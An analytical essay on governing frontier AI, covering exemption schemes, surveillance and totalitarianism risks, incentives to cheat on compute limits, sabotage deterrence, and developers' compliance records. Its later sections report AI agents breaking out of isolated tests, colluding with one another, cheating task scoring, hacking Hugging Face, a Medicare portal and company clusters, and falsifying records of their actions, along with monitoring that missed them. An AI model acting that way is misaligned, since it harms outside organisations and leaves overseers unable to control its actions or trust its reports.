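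Amodei wants supervision to become mandatory. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for compulsory testing by outsiders and a government agency that could block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, as The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit both how fast AI may improve itself and how fast the frontier as a whole advances.

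Such a law would shift some trust from companies to officials and auditors. thezvi suspects that a determined company could game a risk report however it was specified. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find that out.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks before METR's access began, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the controls work. Each should also work with an independent outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports and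 make sure problems are fixed. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

The former official whose criticism appeared in Homeland Security News Wire notes that the companies use the word "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards. He also thinks the Accord doesn't change their commercial reasons for pressing on. His reading of the wording is slightly harsh, since the companies also write that they "are committed to doing this" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), though nobody can enforce that commitment in court.

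Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so each company can presumably choose an auditor it likes. The Accord leaves open turning these measures into law later. It does not limit anyone's computation, so it is an exemption only in the sense that the companies may carry on.

### Why let anyone continue

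Amodei argues that safety researchers need powerful models to study. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

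This is a better argument against the pause proposed in 2023 than against a ban today. Under MIRI's draft, researchers could presumably keep studying existing models while nobody trained anything stronger. Amodei would also have to claim that the important lessons will come from models that do not exist yet. That may be true, but MIRI considers those models too dangerous to build.

Defence is another reason to let some developers continue. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If a secret project trained a model to break into computer networks, defenders with only old models might be helpless. This argument is much stronger if many developers evade the restriction than if it works. Any government could make the same argument, and China would probably want a defensive developer of its own.

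Supporters also expect a few known developers to be easier to watch than many hidden ones. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. They think testing a finished model is too late, because it may gain dangerous abilities during training, so they want constant oversight in one place. Embedded evaluators who follow training as it happens would partly address this concern.

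A legal route might persuade some developers to operate openly, but it would not make the others easier to find. Inspectors would again have to tell permitted clusters from forbidden ones.

### A prize worth capturing

An exemption gives its holder something nobody else is allowed to have. If MAGIC's laboratory succeeded, it would have the only advanced AI in the world. The host country might seize it, or a founding power might pressure its director. Companies could benefit commercially, because strict rules could protect today's leaders from new competitors. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei's essay appeared.

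Hausenloy and colleagues openly accept the monopoly because they think only a monopoly can stop unchecked development. They would make it tolerable by opening membership to every country and sharing the benefits. They argue that most governments would gain influence, because a small group of companies now makes the decisions. That seems right for the early years. But the promise to share is easiest to keep while the laboratory has little worth taking. By the time it had a superintelligence, the other members would have given up any means of building their own.

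Amodei's defenders point to his record. saanyaojha notes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, so he did not invent them to protect a lead. Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that American states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He says a careful company in the lead can get its rivals to adopt better safety practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. This record is decent evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence that a new competitor could afford the rules or that the next head of Anthropic would be as careful.

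The designs also differ in who could take an exemption away, and in several of them no outsider clearly could.

| Design | Who may continue | Who checks them | Who can revoke the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues | One international laboratory | Member states, by means not yet defined | Not stated |
| The 2023 treaty by Miotti | Possibly the researchers of a future agency | The agency itself, with a yearly conference of member states | Left to later negotiations |
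| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, described by Infobae | Anthropic | Six METR researchers, who can publish their findings | Only Anthropic, by choosing to stop |
| The laws that Amodei wants | Companies that meet the legal requirements | Outside testers, auditors and embedded evaluators | A government agency, by blocking or withdrawing a model |
| The White House Accord, described by Business Standard | The six signatories, and everyone else, since there is no cap | Internal teams, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody |

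## The case against trusting governments to enforce it

A total ban and a system of exemptions both need governments that can find computers and switch them off. Some critics fear those governments more than they fear AI developers. Others expect rival states to cheat or stay out, so a restriction would hold back only the countries that obeyed it. A person can hold both views, though they rest on opposite assumptions about whether enforcement would be strong or weak.

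### From large clusters to small ones

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, an AI teaching and research group, made an early case against strong controls in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, and that they would concentrate power and might undo some of society's gains from the Enlightenment. He preferred to support open-source developers, so that everyone has the most powerful models and can work together to counter the harm. Earlier that year, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) had argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

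This objection applies more strongly to an exempt laboratory like MAGIC than to a complete ban. Under a complete ban, nobody would have the technology, although officials would still have the means to enforce the ban.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think those means would have to keep growing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they criticise nonproliferation, or policies that limit how many people or states can obtain powerful AI. They point out that many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and that a government can easily afford to train a leading model. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware lower the cost further. Watching data centres therefore becomes less practical over time, and keeping the restrictions effective would take "increasingly draconian measures".

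If the computation needed for training falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues at MIRI assume, their limit of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year and to one after two and a half. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. The researchers do not know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

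In MIRI's plan, Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that makes AI training more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, and governments would check on them through interviews, informants and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues want these checks to be narrow and unintrusive. But the restrictions might have to expand if researchers found another route to superintelligence, and officials would already be watching people and their ideas as well as data centers. The plan would not last long without the research restrictions, yet they are its most worrying part for anyone who distrusts governments.

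In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan write that nuclear controls were enormously costly, but that a bomb at least needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, and expect rivals to match the leading models within months. They ask supporters of strict controls where they would stop, and whether they would ban openly released models, require approval for every release, or restrict researchers' movement between countries. Without a clear answer, Kapoor and Narayanan expect a permanent expansion of state power over what people may build, publish and study.

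Skeptics of enforcement are too quick to dismiss the chip bottleneck, since training at the frontier still depends on a supply chain that a few companies control. Rivals also catch up within months partly because somebody else has already shown what is possible, and under a global ban nobody would be doing that. The skeptics' argument is stronger against a restriction that has to last for decades. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, notes that a task that needs a world-class cluster will often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. She also thinks opponents of nonproliferation tend to stop after showing that controls would fail, as if that made the danger go away.

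Narayanan and Kapoor propose an alternative they call resilience. Governments would prepare for harm from many sources, for instance by screening synthetic biology orders and helping hospitals and power grids find their security flaws. A society that relied on one restriction would have little to fall back on if someone stole a powerful model. But they concede that some of their measures, such as promoting open models and several competing regulators, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They also concede that nonproliferation looks appealing, and possibly necessary, to anyone who expects one. Much of their disagreement with MIRI is therefore about what AI will become, and only partly about how governments behave.

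Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection applies even if officials never abuse their power. Estimates of AI risk are such beliefs, since forecasters have no set of similar past events to count and no precise model, and their guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Applied strictly, the principle would forbid almost any precaution against an unprecedented disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their 2026 essay that such precaution can be justified, but they want stronger reasons for it, especially where less restrictive measures are available.

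### How much surveillance it might take

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the same reasoning to its extreme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If even one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, threats would not be enough, and governments would have to stop every attempt in advance.

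Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world fills two gaps in governance. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups at home from committing terrible crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim it is true.

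As long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips, a compute restriction mainly has to deal with states and large companies, so it depends more on cooperation between governments than on close policing of citizens. If a handful of chips were enough, it would depend more on policing citizens. Bostrom describes a system that could do this, in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software examines the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 percent of the world's output. MIRI proposes nothing like it, but the example shows how far governments could go if they were determined to prevent every violation.

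Bostrom warns that despots could use the surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could force its views on everyone else. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, people might never get the chance to try an alternative. He declines to say whether the benefits outweigh these risks.

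Waiting until the threat is obvious could leave governments too little time to act, because a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning might come only days or hours before a disaster. Governments could build the system early and leave most of it unused, but Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on. Remote off switches for AI chips raise the same worry on a smaller scale.

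He suggests reducing the risk by requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, and by showing each official only the information they need. The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft provide some shared control, but the draft gives both governments all the information, contrary to his second suggestion.

Bostrom adds that a careful system introduced in calm times might prevent a worse one introduced in a panic. I think this is his best argument to people who fear state power. After a disaster caused by AI, frightened governments would probably accept much harsher controls than inspections of data centres. But the argument works only if the early system stays moderate during a panic.

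### No free country outside

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave an earlier and fuller version of Bostrom's worry about a captured world government in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Caplan asks why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last longer. Nazi Germany fell only because foreign armies crushed it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems were most secure when they were starving millions of people. Successors such as Khrushchev, Gorbachev and Deng changed those systems because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

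Caplan thinks free countries were probably the main reason for this change of heart. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could shut out the world, as North Korea has done, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might become too weak to resist them. The officials of a totalitarian world government would have nothing better to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that its subjects would have nowhere else to go.

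Caplan worries less about surveillance than most critics do. He argues that totalitarian governments already kept their people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so better cameras would do little to prolong their rule. He worries more about tools such as brain scans that could identify secret sceptics inside the ruling party. On his view, the global reach of a compute restriction should cause more alarm than the cameras in its data centres.

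Caplan put a 5 percent chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and then lasting for at least another thousand. His estimate dropped to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25 percent if it fell to one. He admits that these numbers involve guesswork, but the 250-fold difference shows how much weight he gives to having somewhere outside the system.

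A compute agreement would leave every country independent, so on its own it belongs with Caplan's lowest figure. But he also argues that a world environmental agency strong enough to achieve its aims would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, which would make political union more likely. An AI agency would start with a smaller part of the economy, though that part is growing. Caplan also thinks that a few totalitarian states could keep one another stable, which is worrying for a system run by two governments, one of them already authoritarian.

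Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without drastic action. But he doubts that this is often the case, because many problems that once seemed intolerable turned out to be better than the cure. Suppose that a ban would remove a 10 percent risk of extinction, and that lasting world totalitarianism would be as bad as extinction. By a rough calculation from his numbers, the ban would be worth the risk unless it had more than a 40 percent chance of leading to a world government. If it removed only a 1 percent risk, the threshold would be 4 percent. Both thresholds would be lower if endless totalitarianism is worse than extinction, as Caplan suspects it might be.

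### Whether a race would concentrate power even more

Scher and colleagues agree that officials could abuse centralised AI hardware, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers, but argue that continuing on the current path is much more likely to end in authoritarian rule. A private company would probably build the first superintelligence, perhaps with government help and with very little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt would give societies time to decide who should hold such power. In the meantime, Scher and colleagues would limit abuse by defining officials' powers narrowly, sharing control among several countries and making enforcement more transparent.

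The reply compares a restriction with a particular sequence of events, and each step has to happen for the comparison to work:

risk of lasting tyranny from a race = chance that superintelligence arrives soon × chance that its makers can control it × chance that a small group keeps sole control × chance that the group uses it to rule permanently

Multiplying invented chances of 50, 40, 50 and 50 percent gives a 5 percent risk from a race. By this measure, a restriction would be safer if its chance of becoming a lasting tyranny was below 5 percent. If the chance that superintelligence arrives soon is 5 percent instead of 50, the risk from a race falls to 0.5 percent, and the restriction looks much worse. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for when AI can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the gradual pattern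 of earlier technologies, so they have much less reason to accept emergency powers now.

A different difficulty is that MIRI believes a superintelligence built with today's methods would escape its makers' control. If the chance of controlling it is 5 percent instead of 40, the risk of tyranny from a race is only about 0.6 percent, because in most cases there would be no people left to rule. MIRI's case for a ban then rests on preventing extinction, and its reply about authoritarianism adds little. This is consistent, since the reply is meant for readers who are more hopeful about control, but some of those readers will also doubt that one group could keep the technology to itself. Bostrom suggested that an AI breakthrough might let one country subdue the world, but Caplan, in a footnote to his chapter, thought no country could keep a monopoly on such a breakthrough for long enough.

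It also matters whether people could undo a restriction that went wrong. MIRI has the stronger argument here, because the American and Chinese governments could amend or leave its agreement, while nobody could expect to vote out the owners of an obedient superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the United States once restricted encryption software, until court rulings and executive decisions eventually lifted the limits. Under a compute agreement, national courts could still restrain their own officials, but they could not overrule the council that runs it. Caplan would add that reform needs examples of a better policy, and a worldwide ban leaves no country free to provide them.

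### When cheating pays

Even if every government used its new powers only as intended, a restriction could fail because some states hid a project or never joined. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, warns against slowing a country's defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks, and argues that the United States and its allies should keep control over the direction of AI. On this view, the same limit would bind democracies more tightly than closed states. A democracy with a free press and independent courts would find it hard to run a secret cluster for long, while a closed state might manage it. The democracy would give up its lead in exchange for a promise that the closed state could secretly break. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the agreement they propose.

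A simple calculation shows what would tempt a government to cheat. Let obeying the limit be worth 0, and let a successful secret project be worth 100. If others discover the project in time, they stop it and impose a penalty. The expected value of cheating is then:

(1 − chance of detection) × 100 − chance of detection × penalty

The figures below are invented, and only their relative size matters.

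| Penalty if caught | Value of cheating at 10% detection | At 50% detection | At 90% detection | Cheating pays when detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85 | 25 | −35 | 67% |
| 200 | 70 | −50 | −170 | 33% |
| 900 | 0 | −400 | −800 | 10% |

A harsh penalty can make up for poor detection, but only if the cheat expects it to be imposed. Joint sanctions by China and the United States could ruin a small country, but either of them could veto any official penalty against itself, so the top row probably describes those two better than the bottom one. The states most capable of building superintelligence would therefore face the weakest deterrent, and inspectors would need a better than two-in-three chance of catching them in time.

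Suspicion makes cheating more tempting. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a secret project that will succeed, and that it would lose 500 if left behind. It now expects to lose 100 by obeying. If a successful project of its own would prevent that loss, the project is worth 200 to it instead of 100. With a penalty of 200, cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below 50 percent, up from 33 percent. Two governments that would both prefer to obey could each start a secret project because they suspect each other.

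MIRI relies on fear of superintelligence to keep secret projects rare, and that fear also changes the result. Suppose a leader values success at 100 and the destruction of their own country at −1,000. If they see a 10 percent chance that the project would destroy their country, even an undetected project is worth −10. At 1 percent it is worth 89, and cheating becomes attractive again. Persuading leaders of the danger could therefore deter cheating as much as inspections do.

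A state that never signs makes a similar calculation, except that the penalties it weighs are export controls and sanctions. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States to be able to get nearly every other country to join by offering security guarantees and access to permitted AI and, where necessary, applying economic pressure. They are probably right about most countries, but enough states have cheated on past arms-control agreements or refused to join them to show that getting nearly every country to join may not be sufficient.

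### Sabotage in place of a treaty

One alternative doesn't rely on governments promising to obey a limit. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which each superpower held back because the other could destroy it in return. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as strikes on data centres. Proponents think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the leading powers already deter each other this way. States would also use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and would try to keep dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors.

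MAIM avoids some of the difficulties of a treaty. No state can veto its own punishment, because a rival can act alone. Caplan should find MAIM less frightening, because it creates no world authority that could be captured and leaves free countries outside one another's control. But keeping AI from rogue actors would still require governments to track chips and guard models at home, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to nonproliferation would apply to those measures.

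The plan also requires a good deal of trust. Leaders have to trust their spies to find a rival's project before it succeeds, and their hackers to stop it. They also have to trust the rival's judgement. A missile launch during the Cold War would have been a fairly clear signal, but an aggressive bid for dominance is much harder to recognise, since a large data centre might be training a superintelligence or an ordinary commercial model. MIRI's draft at least proposes a specific limit, 10^24 FLOP, that states can argue about. Without an agreed limit, a government could call any successful foreign company a threat and sabotage it for commercial reasons.

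Deterrence lets developers continue until they reach the point at which rivals would attack. If Yudkowsky is right that superintelligence would kill everyone whoever built it, everybody also has to trust that rivals would attack before anyone built it. A multinational project that threatened no government's position might provoke no sabotage and still be lethal.

### Whether threats of force would start a war

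Both MAIM and MIRI's draft rely on attacks against data centres as a last resort, and critics raised the risk of war as soon as Yudkowsky proposed such attacks in 2023. They ask Americans to imagine being the target of such a threat. Suppose China's leader gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, and threatened airstrikes on Silicon Valley if it refused. The United States would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite further demands, and it would probably speed up its research and move its data centres somewhere safer. After six months, China would have to back down or attack a nuclear power. The threat would have made war more likely without making AI any safer.

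Critics add that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI could instead impose sanctions, cut off a country's chips and internet access, or spend vast sums on safety research. They also object on moral grounds to bombing a poor country that had signed no agreement and wanted to train a model to find a cure for a local disease. And an AI that was already hostile might provoke a war by fabricating evidence of a hidden computing cluster.

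Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was describing how to enforce a treaty, and that many treaties are backed by force even when diplomats do not mention it. Under an agreed limit, unlike a sudden ultimatum, every member would know in advance what would provoke an attack. Critics answer that most treaties rely on milder pressure, such as trade sanctions or the threat that other members will stop complying too. MIRI's argument that a frightened government would attack with or without a treaty is harder to dismiss. If so, war could be less likely under a treaty than under MAIM.

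That defence works best for countries that have signed. A nuclear-armed state outside the agreement would face the same ultimatum as the United States in the critics' example, and have the same reasons to refuse. Sabotage by cyberattack would be a more believable threat against it than an airstrike, since its leaders could accept the damage without retaliating in public. But they could repair the damage and start again, and the attackers would then have to decide whether to escalate.

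## Whether developers keep to the limits they accept

Developers would keep some control over AI under either a treaty or the threat of sabotage. Even MIRI's draft treaty would let companies keep running their existing models on thousands of chips and train small new ones without approval. Inspectors would rely partly on what the companies declared.

No developer has yet worked under a compute cap, so the evidence comes from how companies have treated other limits, many of which they set for themselves. A company may break a limit on purpose because keeping it costs too much. It may also break one unknowingly if its AI systems do things its staff fail to notice. A company that discovers a breach may keep quiet about it.

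### Promises that became expensive

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the stricter measures.

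Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the US government had been slow to act on AI safety. One company might also be unable to provide the strongest protections alone: the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Finally, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

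Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two situations. It defines such a model as one able to fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model had strong protections, Anthropic would wait until its own were at least as good. Anthropic decides whether either situation applies, and it expects that it will often lack the information to tell.

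Anthropic has kept some of its safety commitments, but it can also rewrite them, which makes them a poor model for a limit that has to last for decades. It introduced stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, as its policy required, and it says it applied protections even when it was unsure that a model had reached the threshold. It also changed the policy openly, before its models reached the higher levels at which it expected the old rules to become unworkable. But its board could approve the change without anyone else's consent, and Anthropic replaced version 3.0 after 37 days and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. Many outsiders believe that Anthropic broke its commitments, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything, but Anthropic's record doesn't support a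 conclusion that broad.

The episode's implications for a global restriction are less obvious. Anthropic's main complaint was about having to act alone. A global rule would also stop its competitors, which should make the promise easier to keep as long as Anthropic believed they were obeying. If it suspected a secret project abroad, its argument from February would apply again almost word for word. So even a well-meaning developer's reliability depends partly on how well inspectors can monitor everyone else.

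Other companies' records are mixed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House? (2025)* scored 16 companies on the eight White House commitments of 2023. The best scored 83.3 percent and the worst 13.3 percent. Early signatories tended to score higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Companies scored particularly badly on protecting model weights and on third-party reporting. A company with a low score may still have taken some action, since outsiders can see little of how it guards its weights. Weakness in these areas is still a concern, because a compute cap does little about stolen models.

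Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in August and September 2026, which is the best evidence that companies will sometimes make real sacrifices. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes what the company did after its AI systems broke into another firm's servers. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It moved staff to security and safety work and kept its largest planned run on hold, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

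No law required OpenAI to pause, but it did so after a public embarrassment and chose what to stop and when to restart. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, the pause lasted two weeks and the largest run resumed on 28 August. Two weeks is roughly a thirteenth of the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated, so OpenAI gave up far less than it would under a restriction lasting years.

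### What developers know about their own systems

The July incident is more worrying because of what OpenAI did not know. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the scoring. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

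Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do any of this. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. They fixed the problems they could see, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

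In eight days, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at the rate assumed in MIRI's draft could perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times the threshold above which a training run is forbidden. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a better test score, not training a model. But agents that gained control of a data centre could use it for training, and the company might sincerely tell inspectors that nothing unusual was going on.

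OpenAI's explanation gives some reason for hope. The company already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to the tests in question. It believes the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in the public version of ChatGPT. By this account, the company had much of what it needed but gave the least protection to its internal systems, which are also the hardest for outsiders to see.

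Better coverage may not be enough for long. OpenAI blamed both its security and the agents' alignment, meaning how well they pursue the goals their developers intend, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect security controls alone to fail as agents become more capable. That is a problem for MIRI's decision to let existing models keep running, since an agreement signed now would start with much more capable models than those of 2025.

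Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Inspectors checking a developer's declarations would probably rely on such records, so they could receive false information even from a company that was hiding nothing. Rerunning a sample of the declared work would catch some errors but could not reveal work that was never recorded.

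Much of this is public because OpenAI let outsiders in. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at its offices, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to provide a fuller set of transcripts after they complained of gaps. This suggests that the company did not want to hide the affair.

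The investigators still depended on OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information. Those dates left out the earlier incidents during training. METR admits it worried that a serious investigation might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder reported that, for a thorough inquiry, METR would want to run the models itself, interview staff and search the training data. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic have some of this access, but they are also there at the company's invitation.

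### How soon they tell anyone

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar incidents and found that an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November show what happened next. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and, for the hearing, from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

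| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
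| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary inquiry |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 more to report it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he accepted that this response "was not good enough" and that giving partial information would have been better. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

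The email counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company reported something its victim had missed and might never have found. It has also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. Its review of old records covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 GPUs and costs more than $500,000 a day. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have spent far less. The size of the review also suggests that inspectors would struggle to check it independently, because they would need a large computing cluster of their own.

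The Australian government was also slow. News of the breach took nine days to get from an agency inbox to the Prime Minister's office. On 18 September the agency's security chief told the minister's staff he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement. He may have had good reasons, since his staff were still checking how far the agent had got. But under a global restriction, a government might also want to hide a company's violation from rival governments, and a developer that had promptly told its own government might then tell no one else.

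Other disclosures came faster. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, a day after making the connection, although staying silent would have been difficult because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute caught OpenAI models misbehaving during its own tests and contained them within about an hour. The next day the testing firm Irregular notified OpenAI of a separate incident. OpenAI published an account of both incidents in early August. Outsiders ran the tests in these two cases, so OpenAI did not have to discover the problems or decide whether to admit them to itself.

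Anthropic has had breaches too. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The disclosure came up to about four months after the earliest tests, which is no better than OpenAI's record on Medicare, though Anthropic may have been unaware of the breaches for some of that time. It told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

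In another case, OpenAI acknowledged an incident only after others had reported it. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that the company's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant wiki for German software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It said the industry had no clear standard for such reports, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. On 16 September it published its own voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six more cases. The framework is an improvement, but OpenAI can revise it as freely as Anthropic revised its scaling policy.

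### Honest companies that miss things

A developer can report only what it has noticed, so honesty and competence work together:

chance that a developer reports a breach in time = chance that it notices in time × chance that it then reports promptly

Suppose, hypothetically, that a company would notice half of all breaches in time and promptly report 80 percent of those. Outsiders would then hear of 40 percent of breaches. Perfect honesty would raise that figure only to 50 percent, while noticing 90 percent of breaches, with no change in honesty, would raise it to 72 percent. The events of 2026 suggest that OpenAI, at least, is currently worse at noticing breaches than at reporting them. So although there is a fair amount of evidence of good intentions, it can't settle whether a company is safe to leave with thousands of working chips.

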